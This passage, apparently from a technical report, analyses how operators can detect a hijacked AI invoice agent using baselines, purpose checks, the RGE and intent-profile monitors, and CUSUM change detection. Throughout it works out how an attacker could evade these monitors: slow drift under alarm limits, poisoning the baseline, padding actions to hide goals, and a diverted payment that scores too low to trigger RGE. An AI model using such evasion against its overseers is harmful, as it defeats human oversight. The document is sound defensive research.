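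Some difficulties in keeping a baseline current are specific to agents. The operator may extend the invoice agent's job to chasing late refunds, reword its instructions or give it a new tool. The language model's supplier may replace the model with a newer version that might split the same job into different calls. Even if nothing changes, a model can respond to the same bill in more than one way.

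These changes shorten the useful history. Forrest and colleagues built each store for a particular software version, configuration and pattern of use, repeating their standard messages for every variant. By the same standard, if the invoice agent received a new model at the end of day 40, only its last 2,000 actions describe the agent now in service. The other 8,000 still show which suppliers the company pays and in what amounts, because those facts don't depend on the model. It makes sense to keep one baseline for the business, which survives a model change, and another for the agent's way of working, which starts again. An attacker who takes over just after an update has an advantage because the operator expects some odd behaviour that week.

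A new baseline also lacks rare events. The invoice agent's 50 days contain no year-end closing and perhaps no quarterly tax bill. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If 60 kinds of action occur just once among the 10,000, about 0.6% of the next honest actions, or 1.2 a day, will be of a new kind. In the sendmail experiment, the equivalent figure was close to zero after a few thousand calls. An operator can calculate this rate for its own agent from the log before turning the alarm on, and wait or choose coarser categories if it is too high. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it does not cover new tasks.

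### Frozen, moving, delayed and approved baselines

A baseline that never changes goes out of date, so most systems update theirs. In the user-profiling systems that followed Denning's design, profiles changed gradually with the user's habits, and only abrupt changes counted as suspicious. A patient attacker can exploit this by changing behaviour gradually.

Suppose the verifier tracks one figure, the total that the invoice agent pays out each day. It keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and updates it each evening with the day's total $x_t$:

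$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.95\,\mu_t + 0.05\,x_t.$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $x_t$ exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations. An attacker who controls the agent could keep every day's total exactly at that limit. The mean would then rise by $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$ standard deviations each evening, or 4.5 standard deviations after 30 days, without an alarm. On day 31, a total 7.5 standard deviations above the original mean would not raise an alarm either.

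Suppose honest payments average \$20,000 a day with a standard deviation of \$2,000. The alarm tolerates three standard deviations, so the attacker can take \$6,000 on the first day. If honest payments stay exactly at their average and the baseline keeps updating, the attacker takes about \$310,000 in 30 days. With a frozen baseline, the limit would never rise, and the attacker would take \$180,000. Updating makes the theft much larger, but the alarm's tolerance alone would have allowed more than half of it.

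The calculation holds the standard deviation fixed. If the verifier updates the variance in the same way, with weight 0.05 on the latest squared deviation, each day at the limit multiplies the variance by $0.95 + 0.05 \times 9 = 1.4$. After 30 such days the standard deviation is about 155 times its original value, and the alarm is effectively useless. A verifier should therefore cap or freeze the standard deviation, even if it lets the mean move.

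The table compares other update rules on the same terms. It assumes a fixed standard deviation and an attacker who stays at the limit every day. The last column assumes an honest agent whose daily total grows by 0.02 standard deviations a day because the business is growing. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Update rule | Rise in the mean after 30 days of attack | After 60 days | How far the baseline lags honest growth |
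|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.2 after 60 days, and rising |
| Running mean, weight 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Sliding window, mean of the last 30 days | 5.0 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Running mean, using only data at least 30 days old | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The frozen baseline resists this attack completely, but it eventually raises too many false alarms. After 150 days of honest growth, the average day reaches the alarm limit, so about half of honest days would trigger the alarm. Someone will then raise the threshold or turn the alarm off.

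The sliding window adapts fastest to honest growth, but also to an attacker's behaviour. Thirty days after the takeover, a 30-day window contains only the attacker's activity. A ten-day window would reach that point in ten days, while the median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for 14.

A simple improvement is to quarantine new data for 30 days before adding them to the baseline. If someone discovers an intrusion in that time, the operator deletes the quarantined data. The median intrusion would be discovered within 30 days, but the median espionage case lasted 122 days. The delay also makes the baseline lag further behind the agent's legitimate growth.

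The remaining option is to have a person approve each change. This is realistic for the invoice agent, since two unusual actions a day is little to read. It works only if the reviewer compares each day's baseline with the last version that a person examined, rather than with the previous day's. A reviewer who looks only at the daily change would approve a rise of 0.15 on each of 30 days and miss the total rise of 4.5.

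This suggests a combination in which the mean moves automatically, but the system keeps the last approved version and calls for a review when the two differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The attacker at the limit reaches that point after ten days, and honest growth after about 95, so the reviews would be rare. An attacker could delay the review by imitating honest growth and taking very little at a time, and the reviewer would then have to find out why payments have risen. More bills from the same suppliers would be a good explanation, which the reviewer can check against deliveries.

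### Poisoned training data

Poisoning is the manipulation of the data from which a detector learns. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) warned in *Antidote* that detectors that learn normal behaviour from data are vulnerable to poisoning, because an attacker can train them to miss a later attack. They tested several poisoning techniques and developed a defence. The detector they studied monitored backbone networks, the main lines that carry internet traffic between regions. It used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in ordinary traffic, so that the detector can look for anomalies in what remains.

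One way to resist poisoning is to use statistics, such as the median, that a minority of bad data cannot move far. Suppose the verifier uses the median of the last 30 daily totals instead of their mean, and the attacker has controlled ten of those days. If honest totals follow a bell curve, the median rises by about 0.7 standard deviations, however large the attacker's totals are. The mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations even if the attacker stays under the limit, and by any amount if a few huge values get into the data.

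After 16 days, however, the attacker's totals make up the majority and the median follows them. This weakness is serious after a takeover, because all the agent's new actions may be bad and the honest share of any moving window shrinks daily. On a backbone network, by contrast, one attacker's traffic mixes with that of many honest senders, so the bad data can remain a minority. For a compromised agent, robust statistics therefore only delay the attacker's effect on the baseline, in proportion to the length of the window. They work better if the verifier pools data from many agents doing the same job and the attacker controls only a few of them.

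### Telling honest learning from induced drift

Some agents are supposed to change their behaviour as they learn. An invoice agent with a memory might note that one supplier always sends a corrected second bill, and from then on wait a day before paying that supplier. This departs from the baseline, but for a useful reason. A false note in the same memory can produce the same kind of change. If the baseline kept updating, it would eventually have treated the unauthorised refunds in the OpenClaw experiment as normal.

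Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe how such a change spreads. A manipulated observation enters the agent's memory, the memory alters later plans, and those plans lead the agent to call privileged tools. They reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and published materials such as code. Within that selection, persistent and long-horizon threats received less attention than attacks through prompts, memory and tools. They caution that this describes only their selection. Still, an operator will find little experimental evidence on how reliable an agent's baseline remains over months of slow manipulation.

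The origin of a change in an agent's behaviour can sometimes show whether the change is legitimate or the result of compromise. Size and speed are no help, because an attacker can choose them. If the verifier logs every write to the agent's memory together with the source of the content, a reviewer can trace new behaviour back to an employee's instruction or an outside email. Changes to prompts, tools and models should likewise match an entry in the operator's change records. A sensible rule is to quarantine new behaviour until someone has traced it to an authorised change, and only then add it to the baseline. The rule has gaps, because agents pick up a lot from ordinary documents that nobody authorised individually, and an attacker with access to the change records can add a false entry.

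Comparing an agent with similar agents also helps show why its behaviour changed. If a company runs ten invoice agents, a new tax rule should affect all ten, while a poisoned note in one agent's memory should affect only that one. A faulty or hostile model update would also affect all ten, so a change they share is not necessarily safe.

Some poisoned data will get through, and the operator needs a way to remove it. If staff discover on day 80 that an attacker took control of the invoice agent on day 51, every update since then is suspect. The last sound baseline is from the end of day 50, and they can restore it only if they kept a copy. If they don't know the exact day, they must go back further. Weekly copies take up little space, but the oldest must predate the start of the longest intrusion the operator wants to recover from. Logs are commonly kept for only 90 days, so an operator who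 discovers a 122-day intrusion can't use them to rebuild the baseline, because none date from before the attack.

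## Judging purpose from the first actions after compromise

A verifier can also ignore the agent's history and compare its actions only with the declared purpose. This avoids the weaknesses of learned baselines, because a written purpose applies to action 10,001 in the same way as to action 1. But the first actions after a takeover often fit the attacker's purpose and the authorised one equally well.

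### Actions with more than one use

A dual-use action can serve a harmless or a harmful end. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, give examples from malware analysis. A scheduled task may be ordinary automation or a way for malicious code to survive a restart, and an upload to a cloud folder may be a backup or data theft. They warn that the problem can be worse with AI agents, which may approve a transaction, alter a configuration or suppress an alert, all actions that look harmless without context.

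The invoice agent's routine lookups of orders and suppliers are also dual-use. Bayes' rule shows how little a verifier learns from actions like these:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{attacker's purpose})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{authorised purpose})}.$$

If the action is equally likely under both purposes, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the operator puts the chance of a compromise at 1 in 1,000, it is still 1 in 1,000 after four such actions. If an attacker looks up suppliers twice as often as the honest agent does, each lookup doubles the odds, but four lookups raise the chance only to about 1.6%.

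### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long an agent can hide what it is aiming at. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal must show. Let $\Pi^*(G)$ be the set of shortest paths to goal $G$. A sequence of actions $\pi$ is non-distinctive if it begins a path in $\Pi^*(G')$ and also a path in $\Pi^*(G'')$, for two different goals. Then

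$$wcd = \max_{\pi\ \text{non-distinctive}} |\pi|,$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in the sequence.

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates. A five-by-five grid reproduces its numbers. A traveller enters in the middle of the bottom row, and the gates are in the top corners.

- Each gate is six steps away, four up and two sideways.
- A traveller who wastes no steps and moves left must be going to the left-hand gate. A move to the right gives away the other gate.
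- A step up fits both gates, and the traveller can take four of these before having to turn. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 4.

A barrier directly above the entrance reduces this to 0, because the traveller must then start by moving left or right. Both gates are still six steps away, but only five of the 15 shortest paths to each gate remain.

Keren and colleagues wrote a program that tries to make planning problems more revealing by removing as few actions as possible, without making any goal harder to reach. They tested it on four families of problems. It improved 9% to 47% of the problems, depending on the family, and the average gain was between one and about three and a half steps. Most of the problems they tested, then, could not be made more revealing without making some goal harder to reach.

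The measure assumes that the agent takes a shortest path, but an attacker doesn't have to. Suppose the traveller is willing to waste two steps. With the barrier in place, the traveller can go left, up and right, which leads back to the middle column, and then up three times to the top row. After these six steps, both gates are still equally close. The same traveller could also hide the goal for six steps without the barrier, so the barrier doesn't help. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to agents that take inefficient paths, on purpose or naively. A software agent can waste steps by making harmless extra lookups, and an attacker gives up almost nothing by doing this unless the operator limits the number of calls per task.

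The 2014 measure also assumes that the observer sees every action. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* drops this assumption and counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals the goal. It proposes placing sensors to reduce that number. An operator can do something similar by recording another argument of a tool call.

### The invoice agent's shared opening

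Suppose a routine bill takes the invoice agent five calls:

1. Read the bill.
2. Open the purchase order.
3. Look up the supplier.
4. Enter the bill in the accounts.
5. Schedule the payment, giving an amount, a date and a payee account.

An agent redirected by a hostile email makes the same five calls. The amount and date can also be the same, so the two runs differ only in the payee field of the fifth call. The worst-case distinctiveness is 4 if the verifier records arguments as well as call names.

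A shared opening of four steps would matter less if a harmless step came between the first sign of fraud and the payment. Here the payment itself is the first sign, but redesigning the task can change this.

| Design | Calls in an honest run | Shared opening | First sign of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the account in the payment call | 5 | 4 | The payment itself |
| The agent names the account straight after reading the bill, and the payment call cannot change it | 6 | 1 | The second call, with three more before the payment |
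| Payments go only to the account on file, and a separate call changes that account | 5 | Up to 4 | A change of account, which moves no money |

The second design adds a call to every bill, which breaks Keren and colleagues' condition that the goal should stay as easy to reach. Most operators would probably accept the extra call. The third design adds nothing to a routine bill. It gives the verifier a reversible action to stop, but it doesn't shorten the shared opening in the worst case, because the attacker can wait until the end to change the account.

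Neither redesign settles the case of a supplier that really has changed banks. In Keren and colleagues' model, the observer is given every possible goal and the paths to it. The invoice agent's verifier has the account on file but no record of who owns a new one, so someone still has to ask the supplier. The separate call at least confines this doubt to a small part of the agent's work, or 0.2% of actions with 20 genuine bank changes in 10,000, as assumed earlier.

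The same mathematics can help an agent hide its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers both goal transparency and its opposite, goal privacy. An operator should therefore check who requested a change to the agent's tools, particularly one that merges two calls or replaces a fixed list with a free-text field.

### What a single step can show

In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise a takeover from individual actions. They used 216 runs of about five steps each on computer administration tasks. Half were benign. The other half began the same way, then turned to planting a backdoor, stealing data, securing lasting access or deleting logs, all with ordinary system tools.

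Three language models scored every step on nine measures, such as how complex the command looked and whether it acted on files the agent had already seen. The best of the 27 combinations of model and measure reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 73.49%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

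That figure understates how informative single steps are, because the test counted every step of a drifting run as positive, including the opening steps that the run shared with its benign twin. If two of a run's five steps are shared, even a measure that recognised every later step would reach only 80%.

The researchers then had models score how far each action in the same runs deviated in role, goal and evidence, and rated each run by its near-highest score. This gave an AUC between 97% and 99%. Role scores alone gave 92% to 98%, even though the models still scored one action at a time. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from rating whole runs by their most deviant actions, and less from combining the three scores.

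### Scoring role, goal and evidence during a run

The full monitor, which the paper calls RGE, follows a run as it happens. It needs no record of earlier tasks, only a description of the current one. Role means staying within the scope that the user granted, goal means still pursuing the requested result, and evidence means acting on information that the task or the agent's observations support. The monitor works as follows:

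1. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires and what would show that each requirement has been met.
2. After each step, the model fills in a form with fixed categories. For example, it rates the action's fit with the role on a four-point scale from "fully consistent" to "inconsistent".
3. Fixed rules turn the answers into three deviations between 0 and 1, written $r_t$, $g_t$ and $e_t$.
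4. The monitor combines them into one score,

$$u_t = 0.34\,r_t + 0.33\,g_t + 0.33\,e_t + 0.25\,\phi_t,$$

where $\phi_t$ is above zero only if all three deviations exceed 0.40.

5. It keeps a running total, $s_t = 0.85\,s_{t-1} + u_t$, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.65. Further rules can also raise one, for instance if the agent keeps working long after it has finished the task.

In one example, the agent had to change a safety setting in Chrome. Its first four steps followed the normal route through the menus and scored almost zero. At the fifth step, it added an instruction that nobody had authorised. The deviations were 1.00 for role, 0.72 for goal and 0.62 for evidence, which gave $u_5 = 0.93$ and immediately triggered an alarm.

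To test the monitor, He and colleagues built 248 runs from 80 tasks in three existing collections. OSWorld contains desktop computer tasks, FinanceBench asks questions about company filings, and EICU-AC involves queries of hospital records. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the agent in all of them. The runs were of three kinds:

- 80 benign runs;
- 81 drifting runs, each of which copied a benign run exactly up to a chosen step and then took on a different role or goal, or relied on improper evidence;
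- 87 runs that seemed to make progress but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or continued after the task was complete. The paper calls this pseudo-consistency.

The table shows how many runs the monitor flagged when each of the two larger estimator models filled in the form.

| Task collection | Estimator model | Drifting runs flagged | Benign runs flagged | Drift F1 | Pseudo-consistent runs flagged |
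|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-4o | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 95.7% | 30 of 31 |
| OSWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 95.8% | 19 of 31 |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o | 26 of 27 | 0 of 26 | 98.1% | 1 of 26 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 25 of 27 | 1 of 26 | 94.3% | 5 of 26 |
| EICU-AC | GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100% | 1 of 30 |
| EICU-AC | Qwen3.5-9B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100% | 3 of 30 |

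F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real cases that the monitor finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In the second row, precision and recall are both 23 out of 24, so F1 is 95.8%. With both models, Drift F1 was above 93% in every collection, and benign coverage (the share of benign runs without an alarm) was at least 95.8%. The smallest model tested, Gemma-4-E4B-it, raised no false alarms but missed more of the drift in hospital queries.

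These are strong results for a monitor that has no information about the agent's past. In a further test, the researchers kept benign runs unchanged but swapped in the description of a different task. The monitor almost always scored the mismatched version higher, with AUCs from 96% to nearly 100%, so its scores depend on the task.

However, the conditions favoured the monitor. The researchers designed the types of drift around the same three categories that the monitor scores, and the agent drifted on instruction and did not try to evade detection. Two general safety judges, R-Judge and AgentAuditor, averaged only about 30% Drift F1 on the same runs, but both are designed to look for unsafe behaviour, and the researchers used them with default settings.

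F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and the test had about as many drifting runs as benign ones. The invoice agent makes 200 calls a day, five per bill, so it handles 40 bills. Qwen3.5-9B flagged two of 80 benign runs, and at that rate it would raise one false alarm a day. If one bill in 1,000 were fraudulent, only about one alarm in 27 would be real. The monitor would also process roughly a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day to check the agent's calls.

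### When the alarm arrives

With Qwen3.5-9B, the first alarm came on average 0.83 steps after the agent departed from the task in OSWorld, 0.12 steps after that point in FinanceBench and exactly at that point in EICU-AC. These averages include three false alarms, which the monitor raised during the opening steps that the drifting and benign runs share, before any drift had begun.

The point of departure is uncertain by about one step. In a small sample, a second model chose the same step as the researchers 63% of the time and came within one step 84% of the time.

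An alarm at the right step can still be too late, because the monitor reads each action together with its result, after the action has happened. In the Chrome example, the user could reverse the setting. But if the departure is a bank transfer, even a monitor with zero delay reports it after the agent has sent the instruction.

The monitor might not detect the diverted payment. Suppose the estimator rates the payment as fitting the agent's role and continuing its task. It also records that the new account number was not in the original task but that the hostile email, which the monitor counts as evidence, explicitly supports it. With the published weights, the evidence deviation is 0.22 and the total rises by only 0.07. If role and goal looked normal, even the worst possible evidence score would add no more than 0.33, which is too little for one payment to trigger an alarm.

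### Drift without a reference run

The monitor performed much worse on pseudo-consistent runs. Across the three collections and three estimator models, its F1 ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The contrast between collections was clearest with GPT-4o as the estimator, when the monitor caught 30 of 31 such runs in OSWorld but only one in each of the other two.

He and colleagues attribute this to whether the environment shows that a task is finished. In one OSWorld run, the agent set the volume slider correctly at step 4 and then kept confirming the result. The extra steps were visibly unnecessary, and the alarm came at step 6. In a FinanceBench run, the agent finished its answer at step 5 and then added two cross-checks that a careful analyst might make. The total rose to 0.64, just under the limit, so no alarm followed.

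The researchers' figures suggest the threshold was too high for these cases, although they are right that a lower threshold cannot supply evidence that the environment doesn't show. With Qwen3.5-9B, a more sensitive setting raised F1 from 18% to 42% on hospital queries with no false alarms, and from 75% to 94% on desktop tasks. At every setting they tried, at least 91% of benign runs triggered no alarm.

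This problem would arise whenever the invoice agent did more research than a bill required. An attacker who wants to know which suppliers receive large payments could make the agent compare ten past bills before paying the current one. The final payment would be correct, and a cautious bookkeeper might have made the same comparison. An operator can make the extra research visible by defining when work on a bill is complete and treating any further lookup as a new task that needs its own reason.

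### Intent profiles

The monitor derives its reference from a single task, but the invoice agent has a standing job and often no user request to compare with. The Intent Profile that Copty and colleagues extract from an organisation's policies and an agent's configuration suits this situation better. It has five parts, which an operator might fill in for the invoice agent like this:

| Part of the profile | Example for the invoice agent |
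|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid supplier bills correctly and on time |
| Functions | Read bills, match them to purchase orders, enter them, schedule payments |
| Tools | Use the payment tool only for approved suppliers and the accounts on file |
| Data | Read supplier and order records, but not payroll |
| Boundaries | Refuse payments without an order, and refer changes of bank account to a person |

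A language model then gives each interaction one of four labels. It checks for an attack first, so a request with an explicit attack objective is Malicious even if it otherwise fits the agent's job.

- Benign: the request fits the profile, such as a supplier asking when the company will pay a bill.
- Out-of-Scope: the request doesn't fit but is innocent, such as an employee asking the agent to book a flight.
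- Abusive: someone deliberately tries to use the agent for another job, without attacking the system.
- Malicious: the interaction has an attack objective, such as an email telling the agent to ignore its rules and send it the supplier list.

The researchers first tested this classification on 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents. They set each case's correct label before a language model wrote the text, so that the model didn't decide the labels. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. A classifier that saw only the interaction scored 43%. Adding the raw policies and configuration raised this to 45%, and replacing them with the extracted profile raised it to 79%. The F1 for Out-of-Scope requests rose from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile.

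How the information is organised therefore seems to matter as much as having it. But the policies were short synthetic summaries, and a company's real policies may be harder to turn into a profile.

A second experiment more closely resembles late takeover. It used AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle email, travel, banking and workplace messages, and hostile instructions in outside content are meant to redirect them. Of the 10,536 recorded runs, the researchers counted as positive only the 2,480 in which the attack succeeded. All four monitors below used GPT-4o and read the same completed runs.

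| Monitor | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 84.3% | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Run and raw configuration | 89.7% | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| Run and intent profile | 94.9% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares the run with the user's request | 90.9% | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |

The profile monitor had the best AUC, but AlignmentCheck had a clearly better F1. AUC measures how well a monitor ranks runs across all thresholds, while the other three columns use a fixed threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the profile monitor flagged about 730 runs in which no attack had succeeded, compared with about 100 for AlignmentCheck. A better threshold for the profile monitor might close the gap, but operators would have to find it using their own data.

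Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so nearly all the supposed false alarms came from runs in which an attack had failed. An operator might want to hear about failed attacks anyway. The experiment provides little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. It also excludes compromised model weights, which are outside its threat model.

The monitors in this experiment judged completed runs, so an alarm can limit further damage but can't prevent an irreversible act such as releasing money or sending a confidential file. Such acts have to be checked before execution. Copty and colleagues' first classifier runs before execution, but it judges the incoming request and its context, not what the agent will do with them. A polite email announcing a supplier's new bank details contains no visible attack, so the classifier might well label it Benign.

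In a third experiment, with simulated responses, the researchers also used the profile to rewrite or block content before it reached the agent. The average success rate across the four kinds of request rose from 69% without protection to 85%, compared with 78% for an existing filter called DataFilter. The two methods tied at 66% on malicious requests. The agent completed 91% of legitimate requests, down from 97%.

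### How precise the purpose must be

A purpose check can detect an obvious departure the first time it happens, however long the agent has behaved well. If the invoice agent opens the payroll records on day 51, its 10,000 earlier acceptable actions don't affect the result. The check also works against an impostor whose history is a cover, and an operator can use it on a new agent's first day.

These advantages depend on how specific the description of the agent's purpose is. If the purpose is "help the finance team", then opening payroll, emailing a spreadsheet and paying a new account may all fit it. An attacker can take any action the description permits without appearing to drift. Neither He and colleagues nor Copty and colleagues report how detection changes as descriptions become vaguer, so an operator can't assume their results apply to a general office assistant.

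A narrow description removes many of these options, but the attacker can still use the actions that the job requires. The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers, so a fraudulent payment can still fit its description. The operator could stop the diverted payment by adding a rule such as "pay only the account on file", which ordinary software can enforce by comparing two account numbers, without judging intent. It makes sense to turn as much of the purpose as possible into such rules and to save the language model's judgement for what remains, such as whether an unusual bill has a plausible explanation.

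## Setting the alarm and working out how long detection takes

An operator can rarely tell from one action whether an agent is compromised. The invoice agent does something unusual about twice a day when nothing is wrong, so investigating every unusual action would mean looking into about 700 harmless ones a year. The alternative is to add up weak evidence from many actions until it justifies an alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and their results let an operator estimate how long a takeover will go unnoticed.

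### Adding up weak evidence

The theory assumes that behaviour follows one probability distribution, $f_0$, before the compromise and another, $f_1$, afterwards, and that the time of the change is unknown. The verifier's designer wants a short detection delay (the average number of actions between the compromise and the alarm) and a long false-alarm interval (the average number of actions before an alarm when nothing is wrong). These aims conflict. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, warns that a detector built for speed tends to be "trigger-happy".

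Suppose the verifier classes each of the invoice agent's actions as ordinary or unusual, and the share of unusual ones rises from the usual 1% to 3% under an attacker. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action $x$ favours the second distribution over the first:

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

An unusual action scores $\ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10$ and an ordinary one scores $\ln(0.97/0.99) = -0.02$.

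Walter Shewhart's control chart, one of the earliest methods, looks only at the latest observation. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that ignoring the past can make such a chart very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\bigr), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

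The verifier raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

On an average honest day, the invoice agent's two unusual actions add 2.2 to the score and its 198 ordinary ones subtract 4.0, so the score keeps returning to zero. If 3% of its actions are unusual, the six unusual ones add 6.6 and the 194 ordinary ones subtract 4.0, so the score climbs by about 2.6 a day.

Because the score resets at zero, the rule works even when the start of the takeover is unknown. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the score equals the largest total counted from any possible starting point. The verifier in effect tests every starting point at once, using only one addition per action.

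### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(f_1\|f_0)$, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per action after the change. If the share of unusual actions goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, then

$$D(f_1\|f_0) = p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

For a rise from 1% to 3% this gives 0.0132, so each action under attack adds 0.0132 to the evidence on average.

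Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a very long false-alarm interval $\gamma$, the best possible delay is about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)},$$

and that CUSUM achieves it. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, whatever the interval, if the designer sets the threshold to give exactly that interval, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reports. The formula rests on several assumptions:

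- the actions are independent of one another;
- the verifier has the exact distributions from before and after the change;
- behaviour changes once and then follows $f_1$ permanently;
- the delay is an average for the worst case, in which the takeover begins when the score is at zero;
- $\gamma$ is large enough for the approximation to hold.

The last assumption fails for small changes. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied changes that shrink as $\gamma$ grows. They proved that two older approximations become exact in that case:

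$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^{h}-h-1}{D(f_0\|f_1)}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D(f_1\|f_0)}.$$

Data with only two possible values meet the conditions the proof needs. The table shows both methods applied to the invoice agent, with a false-alarm interval of 100,000 actions.

| Unusual actions after the takeover | $D(f_1\|f_0)$ | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with CUSUM set to exactly 100,000 |
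|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 27 actions | About 21 actions |
| 3% | 0.013 | 875 actions (4 days) | About 440 actions (2 days) |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 10,500 actions (53 days) | About 3,300 actions (17 days) |

The 21 comes from following the rule step by step, since the approximations are less accurate for large changes.

The columns differ because Lorden's formula corresponds to a cautious threshold of $\ln(100{,}000) = 11.5$. For the 3% change, a threshold of about 6.8 is enough for an interval of 100,000 actions between false alarms. An operator who copies the textbook threshold of 11.5 would lengthen that interval to more than ten million actions and roughly double the detection delay.

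Both methods show broadly that CUSUM catches a conspicuous attacker within hours, but one who raises the share of unusual actions by half a percentage point can go undetected for weeks. CUSUM is already optimal on this measure, so no other rule using the same data would do better. Faster detection would require different data, such as a feature on which the attacker and the honest agent differ more.

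Even 21 actions may be too many, because they cover about four bills and four fraudulent payments could go out before the alarm. The harm done by then depends on what the actions do as well as how many there are.

These delays are also averages, and single runs vary widely. Xie and colleagues simulated a series whose mean rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a run in which a different rule took around 500 observations to detect a change of the same size. An operator should therefore plan for delays well above the average.

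### Choosing which change to look for

CUSUM needs a guess about how the agent will behave under attack, because $f_1$ appears in every score. The next table shows how a wrong guess affects the detection delay. Each row is a CUSUM with a false-alarm interval of about 100,000 actions, and the entries are approximate delays, measured in actions.

| Setting: share of unusual actions expected under attack | Actual share 20% | Actual share 3% | Actual share 1.5% |
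|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 1,700 | 22,000 |
| 3% | 35 | 440 | 6,000 |
| 1.5% | 60 | 600 | 3,300 |

A verifier set for a blatant attack does badly against a quiet one. With the 20% setting, the score tends to fall when 3% of actions are unusual, so the alarm goes off only when unusual actions happen to cluster. Setting the verifier for a quiet attack does less harm. The 1.5% setting catches a blatant attacker after 60 actions instead of 21, which is still the same day, but about eight more bills get through.

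*Many Steps into One* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work on wrongly set CUSUMs that the delay can even be longer than the false-alarm interval. This would happen if an attacker used the invoice agent only for routine lookups and the share of unusual actions fell to 0.5%. The score would then reach the threshold less often than when the agent is honest.

One remedy is to test for several sizes of change together. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) compares a monitor that looks for one fixed size of change with one that averages the evidence over many sizes. With the first, the number of harmful events above the normal rate can grow in proportion to time. With the averaging monitor, which permanently revokes an agent's authority when it raises an alarm, this excess grows only about as fast as the square root of time.

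In a live test against an adversary that could see the monitor's rule and current score, mixed monitoring cut security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. Agents whose authority the monitor had revoked also completed fewer tasks, which may explain part of the drop.

### False alarms across many agents

With a false-alarm interval of 100,000 actions, an invoice agent that takes 200 actions a day triggers a false alarm every 500 days on average. A company with 1,000 such agents gets two false alarms a day, or 730 a year.

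If attackers took over one of these agents each month and every takeover eventually triggered an alarm, only 12 of about 740 alarms a year would be real, or one in 62. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, because it examines far more honest behaviour than attacks.

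The effect is just as strong for single actions. If one agent in 1,000 is compromised and 20% of its actions are unusual, compared with 1% for the others, the chance that a given unusual action comes from the compromised agent is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.20}{0.001 \times 0.20 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 2\%.$$

Lengthening the interval between false alarms eases the base-rate problem. It adds little delay if the change in behaviour is large, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval. Raising the interval from 100,000 to a million actions cuts the company's false alarms to one every five days, and about one alarm in seven would be real. Detection then takes about five more actions if 20% of the attacker's actions are unusual, 175 more if 3% are and about 2,000 more if 1.5% are.

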